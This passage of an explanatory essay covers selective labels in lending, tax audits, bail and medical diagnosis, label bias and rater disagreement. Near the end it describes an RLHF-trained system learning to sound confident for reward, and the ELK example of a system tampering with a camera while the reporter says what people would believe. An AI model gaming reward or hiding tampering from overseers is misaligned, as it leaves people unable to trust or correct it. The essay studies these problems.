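If no alternative passes this test, the current model may or may not be on the frontier. Liu and colleagues can also map every point that could be on the frontier, though different points may require contradictory assumptions about the same missing outcomes. If selection on observables and positivity both hold, weighting identifies the whole frontier. Their results for unrestricted selection require recorded outcomes of both types for every kind of case, so the results don't cover people whom an institution always refuses. The researchers have not yet applied the method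 to real data.

### Wide ranges that still support a decision

Even a wide range can be enough for a yes-or-no decision. A lender that can tolerate a 30 percent default rate can approve the 100 applicants if it believes their default rate is between 10 and 26 percent. Mansouri applies the same reasoning to a model's worst errors, measured by the average loss in a small share of cases, such as the worst 5 percent. If the upper bound on that average is below the acceptable limit, the model passes under every outcome that the assumptions allow.

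If the range includes the limit, it can still show which missing outcomes to look for. A missing outcome is more useful to recover if its probability is very uncertain and the model's loss depends heavily on it. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayments and recovering some of them. When he recovered about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes, starting with the most useful, he removed a median of 61 percent of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16 percent when he recovered the same number at random.

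## Collecting the missing outcomes through random audits and trials

Mansouri could recover the missing repayments because he had hidden them himself. But a bank has to lend money to some of the people it would normally refuse to find out whether they would repay.

Suppose the bank with the 100 identical applicants earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $850 on each default, so it breaks even when 15 percent of customers default. Over several months, it lends to 100 people with this record, chosen at random from those the loan officer wanted to refuse. About 40 of them default, and the bank loses about $25,000. It can now estimate the default rate among refused applicants at 40 percent, give or take 10 points, which puts the rate for all applicants between about 18 and 26 percent.

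That is enough to stop the bank from replacing the officer with the model. The bank earns $3,000 per 100 applicants with the officer and would lose $7,000 with the model, which approves everyone. The sample therefore pays for itself once the bank has avoided using the model to decide on 250 applicants. Greater precision soon becomes expensive, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many loans.

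Random selection works because nothing the officer noticed about an applicant can affect the draw. Selection on observables and positivity, which the bank previously had to assume, now hold by design. But random selection doesn't change how the bank defines a default or how the loan itself affects the borrower. For example, if the bank charges the sampled applicants 24 percent interest, it learns only who repays at that rate.

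### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits using rules, risk scores and staff judgment, so the results mainly describe returns that already looked suspicious. Its National Research Program also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, checking nearly every line of the return. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used 71,878 of these research audits from 2010 to 2014, along with about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 ordinary audits for 2014.

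They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Because the IRS doesn't record race, the researchers calculated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They got the lower figure by counting someone with a 70 percent probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. They got the higher figure by fitting a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and comparing its values at 0 and 100 percent. Voter records from North Carolina, which include race, supported the assumption that the true ratio lies between the two figures.

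The IRS knows whom it audited, so this estimate didn't need the random audits, but they help to explain the gap. Much of it arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Differences in unpaid tax don't explain this. When Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into tenths by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants had the higher audit rate in every tenth.

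The researchers then used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. A model that predicts overclaimed refundable credits, the stated aim of the IRS's main EITC audit programme, selects Black claimants more often than others, while one that predicts total underreported tax selects them less often.

Ranking taxpayers by total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits can reverse their order. In a made-up example, a builder hides most of the income from a small business, which saves $4,000 in tax and makes the builder's income look low enough for a $2,000 credit. A nurse claims a $3,000 credit for a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year. The nurse is the better case to audit if the measure is overclaimed credits ($3,000 against $2,000), but the builder is better if it is total underreporting ($6,000 against $3,000). In the real data,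 the claimants who underreported most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

As with health costs and health needs, much of the racial gap comes from the choice of label. Ordinary audits alone would probably not have revealed this. The IRS conducts 94 percent of its EITC audits by post, and postal audits usually check only a few items, so they would rarely uncover the builder's income. The choice of label doesn't explain the whole gap in audits, which is larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data, such as custody records, may predict errors better for some groups than for others. They cannot publish the details of the IRS's own model because they are confidential. Switching the label to total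 underreporting would make each audit more expensive but uncover more unpaid tax.

A random audit records only what the auditor finds. Even a line-by-line check may miss cash income that left no paper trail. In mail audits, the IRS generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply, even if the claim was valid. If research audits share these faults, they make the builder look more honest, and people like the nurse less honest, than they are. Correcting the faults would then probably strengthen the finding that a focus on total underreporting shifts audits away from Black claimants.

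Thorough audits are also expensive, which keeps the programme small. It reaches about one return in 10,000 each year.

### Loans granted without a credit score

Lenders rarely accept applicants at random, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from one that came close, Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. Of 59,593 applications, the company accepted 39,579 in the usual way and rejected 18,047. It gave the remaining 1,967 applicants a loan without scoring them, and they defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of the customers accepted in the usual way. How much the extra defaults cost the company depends on the size of the loans and how much it recovered.

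With a sample of 1,967 customers, the overall default rate can be estimated to within about 2 percentage points. For a subgroup of 100 people, the margin can be as wide as 10 points. The data had more features (2,410) than the sample had customers, so a sample this size is much more useful for testing a model than for training one.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested reject inference on randomly approved loans. Most earlier studies had tested their methods on accepted applicants, which the researchers found to be misleading. Their conclusion that reject inference helps only modestly is therefore better supported than those of most earlier studies.

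Tests on accepted applicants also tend to make a model look too good. For the 100 identical applicants, a predicted risk of 10 percent has a Brier score of 0.09 on the loans the officer approved. On a random sample of all such applicants, the same prediction would score about 0.19, roughly twice the error.

A random sample can also show whether weighting would have been enough. If a lender's past decisions depended only on recorded features, weighted results for accepted applicants should match the random sample wherever the lender accepted some similar people. Kozodoi and colleagues give examples of how this assumption can fail even when a score guides the decisions. Staff may override the score because of a court judgment against the applicant, or new privacy rules may remove a feature that the lender used in the past. Even if the lender doesn't know which of these happened, a large mismatch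 would be a reason not to rely on the weights.

### Showing a judge the score at random

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which no one was released or detained at random. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout from the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that scores defendants on their criminal history and age. The printout came with a recommendation to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout.

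In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the trial's cases. They count a decision as wrong if it gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or cash bail to someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but the trial shows whether the score made it more common.

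In the analysis of missed court dates, 51.64 percent of defendants in the group without the score received a signature bond and came back to court, compared with 51.05 percent in the group with the score. The case number determined each defendant's group, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would come back on a signature bond. The estimated share who faced cash bail unnecessarily was therefore 0.59 percentage points higher in the group with the score.

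The table applies this calculation to the counts that Imai and colleagues published. It shows the change, in percentage points of all cases, when the judge saw the score.

| Outcome | Signature bond followed by failure | Unnecessary cash bail | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

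Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of the three outcomes. The simple differences in the table have margins of error of about 5 to 7 points, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. The judge responded slightly to the printout, agreeing with the recommendation in 76 percent of cases with the printout and 70 percent without it.

D’Amour points out that this comparison needs only the two quantities that evaluators already use, the failure rate and the acceptance rate. Let ℓ be the harm of one unnecessary cash bail divided by the harm of one failure. Then

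change in harm = (1 + ℓ) × change in failures − ℓ × change in signature bonds

where both changes are shares of all cases. For missed court dates, failures rose by 0.2 points and signature bonds fell by 0.4. If both errors are equally bad (ℓ = 1), the result is 0.8, as in the table.

The trial shows less about how an algorithm would perform if it decided alone. In the 943 cases without the printout, the judge required cash bail from 89 defendants for whom the algorithm recommended a signature bond. The algorithm was wrong about all 89 if every one of them would have failed on a signature bond, and the judge was wrong about all 89 if none would have. The difference between their error rates can therefore vary by 178 cases in 943, or 19 percentage points. Using both halves of the trial narrows this range, because the judge's decisions with the printout reveal some outcomes that the decisions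 without it leave hidden.

The bounds were still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would impose more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, the algorithm's total error rate was also higher. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that, the data were inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the algorithm.

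Algorithms did better than judges in the studies in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but those studies compared them at the same release rate. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in 25 percent. Some of the algorithm's extra errors may therefore come from a strict cut-off rather than from poor ranking of defendants.

Researchers can use the same data to test any other algorithm that needs only the recorded information. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it also required too much cash bail. Current models are far more capable, and the researchers could test them without running a new trial.

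The trial could miss a benefit if the judge learned from the printouts which facts matter and applied this to odd-numbered cases. The analysis also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have failed on a signature bond, even if cash bail didn't prevent the failure. About a quarter of the defendants who had to post cash bail missed court anyway. Imai and colleagues try to separate the failures a stricter decision would prevent from those it wouldn't, but this requires stronger assumptions.

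### Simulated patients and invented test results

Medical researchers can avoid experimenting on real patients by using simulated ones. In October 2026, Microsoft announced such a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through past cases, starting from a short summary and then asking questions and ordering tests. 박 (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The system was right on 83 percent of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. The system was right on 80 percent of cases from US emergency admissions, and physicians on 47 percent.

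A past case contains results only for the tests that the original doctors ordered. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers handled requests for other tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers each request. At first, it replied "not available" when the file had no result, but this revealed which tests the original doctors had not thought worth ordering and so discouraged other reasonable approaches. The researchers therefore changed the Gatekeeper to invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. *SDBench*, their web page for the 2026 version, describes the same procedure.

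For the earlier version, physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, both real and invented. They flagged 8 as possible problems and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. This is good evidence against leaks, but it doesn't show that an invented result matches what the test would have found, because nobody performed the test.

Suppose the original doctors diagnosed pneumonia and missed a small tumour. If MAI-DxO orders a scan they never ordered, the Gatekeeper will probably describe a scan that fits pneumonia alone. If MAI-DxO suspects a tumour anyway, the scoring will count that diagnosis as wrong because it treats the published diagnosis as correct. The simulation therefore cannot reward a system for finding what the original doctors missed. Invented results may also be tidier than real ones, with fewer ambiguous shadows and false alarms, which would make extra tests look more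 useful than they are.

The physicians also received invented results, so this problem is unlikely to explain a 47-point lead on the hardest cases. It matters more when someone uses the 83 percent figure to predict accuracy with real patients. 박 also notes a criticism that hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whom the study didn't test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where any tests that doctors order at the system's suggestion will have real results.

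### When randomizing is justified

The missing outcomes appear only when an institution releases, lends or tests where it normally wouldn't, so courts don't need to jail anyone by lottery to observe them. There is a strong objection to such a lottery, which is that it would take away defendants' freedom to collect data.

To learn how high-risk families fare without a support worker, a service has to leave some of them without one. This is easiest to defend when there are too few workers for everyone, because some families will go without anyway and a lottery is a reasonable way to choose among those with similar needs.

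Extra releases, loans and tests can also do harm. A released defendant may injure someone who never agreed to the experiment. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused, and catheterisation can injure a patient who didn't need it. Audits burden honest taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of the poorest taxpayers during an audit, and that audits can deter people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. Taxpayers also cannot decline a random audit, whereas patients can consent to a trial and loan applicants have at least asked for a loan.

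But an institution that never randomizes can also keep harming people without finding out, as when a court detains defendants who would have caused no trouble. Chance already affects these decisions, since a defendant's release can depend on which judge is on duty. Courts therefore have reason to learn what they can from differences between judges before they run an experiment, though the existing role of chance doesn't justify adding more.

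Borderline cases are often the cheapest to randomize. With the bank's figures, a loan to someone with a 16 percent risk of default loses $10 on average, while one to someone with a 40 percent risk loses $250. A sample of 100 borderline loans would cost $1,000, compared with $25,000 for 100 of the riskier loans. The borderline sample would also help the bank decide whether to move its cut-off slightly, because that decision affects only people near the cut-off.

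Randomizing decisions is also useful where a person and an algorithm disagree. D'Amour traces the uncertainty about an algorithm acting alone to the people whom the human refused and the algorithm would accept. Dane County had 89 such defendants in 943 cases. If a court gave a random half of these defendants a signature bond, it could estimate the missing outcomes by changing about one decision in 20. The experiment would not make any decision harsher. The court could leave out defendants charged with serious violence, though it would then learn nothing about them.

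Randomizing only borderline cases won't expose a mistake that makes people look far from the border. If a bank wrongly believes that nobody from a certain district will repay, no applicants from that district will enter the sample. The bank can guard against this by also giving applicants it would clearly refuse a small chance of a loan. If that chance is 1 percent, weighting counts each such loan 100 times, so the bank may need years of data before it can trust the estimate. But the sample helps keep a feedback loop from hiding the mistake permanently. For some decisions, such as releasing a defendant who has threatened to kill a witness, even a 1 percent chance would be indefensible, and the court has to settle for bounds instead of an estimate.

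## Labels for which the official decision may be the only standard

A random sample can show what happened to people whose outcomes an institution never recorded. It is less clear what a sample could reveal about a label such as "guilty" or "ineligible", which an official creates by deciding. A simple argument suggests that such labels can't be wrong:

1. A label is wrong only if it fails to match some fact.
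2. For legal guilt, eligibility for a benefit or a breach of a website's rules, the authorised decision settles the matter.
3. So there is no fact behind these labels that they could fail to match.

If the official decision is the only standard for labels of this type, a developer can train a model on past decisions without worrying about label bias, and a model that predicts every decision correctly makes no errors.

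### Final decisions can still be mistaken

The weak point is the phrase "settles the matter", because an official decision can take effect and still be wrong. Suppose a family earning $1,800 a month applies for a benefit with an income limit of $2,000. The caseworker types $2,800 by mistake and refuses the application. The family gets no money unless someone overturns the refusal, even though its payslips prove it was eligible under the institution's own rule.

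In a 1975 essay on the things people do by speaking, the philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of official statement. The first kind makes something so just by being said, as when someone with the right authority appoints a chairman or declares war. The second kind changes a person's status but also makes a claim about what happened, as when an umpire calls a player out or a judge declares a defendant guilty. Because a verdict includes such a claim, a judge can lie in giving one, which isn't possible in declaring war.

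*Final But Not Infallible* (1998) describes a similar point by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a game, the score is whatever the scorer says it is, but the scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule. Without the rule, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The paper also discusses the puzzle that if a verdict makes someone guilty, even a false verdict seems to become true once the judge delivers it. It argues that a verdict ends the dispute between the parties but starts another, in which the judge has to defend the decision with reasons. A false verdict is therefore still false, even though it counts in law until a court overturns it.

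Appeals would make little sense if decisions couldn't be mistaken. A reversal is good evidence that the original decision was wrong, though the higher court may be the one in error. Because of the selective labels problem, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how often officials make mistakes. It covers only people who appealed, who may have had stronger cases or more money. An institution could get a better estimate by having other officials review a random sample of its decisions.

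Disagreement between officials is harder to interpret when the rule leaves room for judgment. Suppose two caseworkers receive copies of the same file, and only one approves it. If the rule is an income limit, one of them has made a mistake. If the rule covers "reasonable" housing costs, both decisions may be acceptable. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, but denied that this turns judging into "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. A caseworker who refuses the application because the applicant was rude is wrong under either rule.

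### A flawed conviction that still counted

The claim that a label is wrong only if it doesn't match some fact is more defensible, as long as "facts" include what the rules require and whether officials followed them. People also have to specify what they are using the label for.

George Lewis pleaded guilty to breaking and entering in Florida in 1961. In 1977, he was found with a gun in Virginia, and federal law barred convicted felons from having one. He argued that the 1961 conviction was invalid because he'd had no lawyer. In *Lewis v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he'd had no lawyer but still ruled, by six votes to three, that he counted as a felon until a court threw out the conviction or he obtained a pardon or similar relief. Lower appeals courts had disagreed on this question.

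The Supreme Court had already ruled that prosecutors could not use a conviction with this flaw to obtain a longer sentence for a later crime or to attack a defendant's credibility. The same entry in a criminal record could therefore be used for one legal purpose but not for others. A developer predicting who may legally own a gun can treat the entry as correct, but one predicting burglary needs to know whether Lewis broke into the building, which the lack of a lawyer neither proves nor disproves.

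### Defaults and diagnoses in two senses

Some labels use one word for both an official status and a fact about the world, which makes them seem beyond dispute. "Default" can mean that a borrower is unable to pay or that a loan meets a legal definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) puts a borrower in default when they are more than 90 days late on a material debt, or when the lender considers full repayment unlikely without steps such as selling the collateral. A rich borrower who forgets a large payment for 91 days meets this definition, while one who has lost a job and is paying with relatives' money may not.

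Changing the terms of a loan can also count as a default. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has kept its threshold for restructured debt at a 1 percent loss of present value (what the future payments are worth today). If the debt is worth $10,000, a $90 loss is below the threshold and a $110 loss is above it, though the borrower's finances may be the same in both cases.

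Diagnosis codes have a similar double meaning. Under the CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the US rules for medical coding, a doctor's statement that a patient has a condition is sufficient for a code, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" when an inpatient is discharged, the coder records pneumonia as if it were certain, but for an outpatient with the same note, the coder records only what is known, such as a cough. Both codes are correct for billing, but a researcher who reads them as diseases will think only the inpatient had pneumonia. A few conditions, including HIV and COVID-19, need confirmation in either setting.

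### Three kinds of target

The table sorts the running examples by what makes a label right or wrong.

| What the target is | Examples | What could show that a label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An independent fact | Whether someone committed a burglary, has cancer, hid income or can afford a loan | Victims' reports, biopsies, random audits, bank statements |
| A rule applied to facts | Legal guilt, tax owed, eligibility for a benefit, breach of a content rule, default under EU law | New facts, a misreading of the rule, a second review of the same file |
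| A status created by the decision | Released on bail, approved for a loan, barred from owning a gun | A clerical error, an official who lacked authority, a later order replacing the decision |

One case can involve all three. The family's income is an independent fact, its eligibility depends on a rule, and being refused is a status. Whether a detained defendant would have returned to court belongs in the first row, even though nobody can observe it.

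The argument that labels can't be wrong works only for the last row, and even there the record can contain a clerical error. Institutions rarely need a model to find out what status they have given someone. But a lawyer might want to predict how a court will rule, and for that purpose the ruling is the target. The problem is then with the model's inputs. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that many models predict judgments from the "legal facts" of a case, meaning the facts as determined by the judge. Judges usually finalise these only when they reach the judgment, so a lawyer doesn't have them in advance. Such a model can look accurate because its inputs already reflect the judge's conclusions, just as a sepsis model can look accurate because it uses the doctor's order for antibiotics.

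### Describing a dog and judging a violation

When a label depends on applying a rule to facts, developers might hope to avoid officials' judgments by asking people to describe each case and letting a computer apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether a case breaks the rule.

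The researchers invented four codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited online workers in the US and Canada to label them. Twenty workers saw each item without the code and said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any feature as a violation. Another 20 read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

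Labels from people who only described the items led to more violations than labels from people who judged whether the items broke the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. A gap of that size can change a majority decision. If 12 of 20 people in the first group call a dog large but only 8 of 20 in the second say it breaks the rule, the dog is banned under the first group's labels and allowed under the second's.

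The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals, and it was 63 percent among meals on which the describers disagreed substantially. A test at the 5 percent level can flag up to about 3.5 percent of comments by chance, so a significant result is weak evidence about any particular comment.

Telling the describers what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, didn't remove the gap. Part of the gap could come from asking three questions instead of one. If people wrongly tick each feature 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of harmless items would get at least one tick. But people who knew the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this probably doesn't explain all of it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the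 doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against the direct judgments. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations. The loss was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

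These tests show that the two sets of labels aren't interchangeable, but they can't show which is right. A model trained on direct judgments would presumably do worse if tested against descriptions. Balagopalan and colleagues lean towards the direct judgments, because an automated system is supposed to reproduce them, but they call the proper order of fact-finding and judgment an open question. Their workers had no authority over any real code. The researchers also chose items in which a violation was at least arguable, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary cases. An institution could measure the gap in its own cases by having its officials label a sample both ways.

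### When labellers disagree

Developers often treat disagreement among labellers as noise and keep the majority's answer. This makes sense for careless slips, which a larger group will usually outvote, but *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on language tasks in which disagreement persisted as more people gave ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a technical fault. It cites a finding that people disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI answers, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

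Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to tell error from interpretation. They write the answer that person *i* considers right for item *j* as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the shared interpretation of the item and δᵢⱼ is that person's stable departure from it. The label can also depend on how difficult the item is (βⱼ), on the person's general habits (ρᵢ) and on passing causes such as tiredness (σᵢⱼₜ, where *t* is the occasion). If an item has one true answer for everybody, δᵢⱼ is part of the error. If people can reasonably read it differently, δᵢⱼ is part of what the label is supposed to measure.

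They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. People can reasonably disagree about whether "some guests left early" implies that not all of them did, because it doesn't in strict logic but usually does in ordinary conversation. Someone who misread "left" as "arrived", however, would be wrong. Two months later, the same four people checked all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

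When people reject their own earlier answer, that answer was probably an error, because they are judging it by their own standard. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, partly because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that people rejected their own answers were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People often disagreed with the majority on these items and still stood by their reasoning.

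The researchers also measured what made a checker more or less likely to accept an answer.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who checked the answer | 1.16 |
| Which item it was | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of writer and checker | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the answer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single shared truth. The table only partly supports this. By their criterion, individual interpretations should make the writer and the pair matter much more than the item, but here the item matters more than both. The 16 pairs also appear to include each person checking their own answers, which could explain some of the variation between pairs. All these estimates are rough because they come from only four people. The safest reading seems to be a mixture of difficult items and personal standards.

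Chew and colleagues also caution that an interpretation isn't valid just because certain people consistently agree on it. Those people may share a bad shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because both use the same words.

How a developer should handle stable disagreement depends on what the label is meant to capture. If two radiologists consistently disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, one of them is wrong, and a biopsy can show which. If two readers disagree about whether a comment offends them, both can be right, and a majority vote would discard a correct answer. If two moderators disagree about whether the comment breaks a website's rule, the rule may be too vague to settle the question. The website's operator then has to choose an interpretation before anyone can count either moderator's label as an error.

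## Training and overseeing AI with human judgments as the answer key

A website's operator can decide what the website's own rule means, but has no such authority over whether a medical answer is correct or a computer program works. Developers who train an AI system for tasks like these rarely have a known correct answer for each one, so they often ask people to judge the system's answers.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read a request and two possible answers, and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A common formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

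P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that raters prefer 73 percent of the time therefore scores about 1 point higher than the alternative. The developer then trains the AI system to write answers with high scores. Raters never see most of these answers, because the reward model scores them instead.

Here the target, Y*, is whether an answer is correct or helpful, and the label, Y, is the raters' choice. Suppose two answers are equally correct but raters pick the more confident one 60 percent of the time. The reward model will give the confident answer about 0.4 extra points. An AI system gains those points every time it sounds confident, so a mild preference among raters can lead the system to sound confident all the time. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which limits this effect but doesn't correct the label.

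### Errors that more raters cannot remove

For rater i and answer j, we can write

rating_ij = truth_j + shared error_j + noise_ij

Noise covers slips and passing moods, which differ from one rater to the next. A shared error is a mistake that most raters make on the same case, perhaps because a wrong answer sounds plausible to anyone without specialist training. Averaging the ratings of n people divides the variance of the noise by n and leaves the shared error as it was. (This assumes that the question has one right answer, so it doesn't cover labellers who can reasonably disagree.)

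The table compares two groups of raters who answer yes-or-no questions. In both groups, each rater is right 80 percent of the time. The first group's errors are independent. In the second group, everyone is wrong together on 15 percent of cases. On the other cases, the raters err independently and each is right 94 percent of the time.

| | Independent errors | Errors partly shared |
|---|---|---|
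| One rater is right | 80% | 80% |
| A majority of five is right | 94% | 85% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 91% |
| Five raters are right when they all agree | 99.9% | 81% |

Even a thousand raters from the second group would not get past 85 percent. Yet this group looks better to a developer who checks how often raters agree. Without the right answers, the developer can hardly distinguish its members from independent raters who are right 95 percent of the time. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method designed around this ambiguity. The method jointly estimates the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the people and AI models judging it share a bias, and updates both as new judgments come in.

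Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, though a developer without the answer key wouldn't know which model that was. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

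Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. Ten AI judges who read the same 100 answers don't provide 1,000 independent observations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two systems in up to 28 percent of comparisons where a test that allowed for correlated votes found none. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, worked better.

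For training, it also matters whether the same error recurs from case to case. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested this on a small language model by reversing 20 percent of the correct-or-incorrect labels on its answers and comparing the resulting training update with one based on correct labels. On the paper's measure, 1 means the errors do no harm to the update's direction and 0 means the update contains no useful signal. Random reversals scored 1.01. When the researchers instead marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the score fell to 0.29. With 31 percent of labels reversed this way, it was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction.

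In the same experiment, majority votes were less harmful than their error rate suggests. The majority's mistakes were each specific to one question, so the model had no general pattern to learn from them. A false belief about one historical date, even if every rater holds it, mostly damages answers about that date, whereas a shared preference for short answers affects everything the model writes.

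*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions can produce the more damaging kind of error, in which raters who share those conditions may be biased the same way on a whole class of requests. The reward model will probably learn that bias. The paper relies on evidence from other kinds of machine learning, where larger datasets did not reliably prevent a bias from growing. This evidence does not show how large the effect is among real raters.

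### A model of judges' decisions that beat the judges

A model trained on human judgments can still outperform the people who made them, because it can average out the noise in their decisions. Bail data from New York City provide an example. Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict whether defendants would miss court and another to predict whether judges would detain them. The second model learned only from the judges' decisions, not from what defendants did after release.

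The researchers began with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released. They then simulated detaining more of them, starting with those the model predicted a judge would be most likely to detain. The table compares this simulation with what the next most lenient fifth of judges did.

| | Rise in detention | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
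| Model of judges, same rise in detention | 6.6 points | 13.4% |
| Model of judges, same fall in failures | 4.7 points | 9.9% |

The model did better than the judges even though it lacked the unrecorded information they see. This suggests that the information did not help them, and that when they departed from their usual pattern, they were mostly reacting to something irrelevant or giving too much weight to what they saw.

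Pooling the wisdom of many judges can't be the whole explanation for the model's advantage. Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and each of these models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. A model can therefore beat people just by applying one judge's habits more consistently.

But the model of judges' decisions achieved only about half the improvement of the model trained on defendants' behaviour. The gap presumably comes from mistakes that judges made consistently, such as giving too little weight to something in the criminal record. A model that imitates judges learns those mistakes too. The researchers could measure the gap only because courts record who fails to appear. A developer who had only the judges' decisions would have seen a model that predicted them imperfectly, and could not have known that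 its departures from them were improvements.

### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

A more capable model poses a further difficulty because it may have information that the people judging it lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions, then chooses actions that lead to a video people like. Some actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, while the video still shows a diamond. To predict that video accurately, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though a person watching would see nothing wrong.

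The developers would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They therefore add a component, called the reporter, which answers questions using the model's internal calculations. They train it on simple situations in which people can be confident of the answer. The report describes two reporters that this training could produce:

- A direct translator finds the relevant information in the model's calculations and puts it into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at every point in the building, for instance, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
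- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

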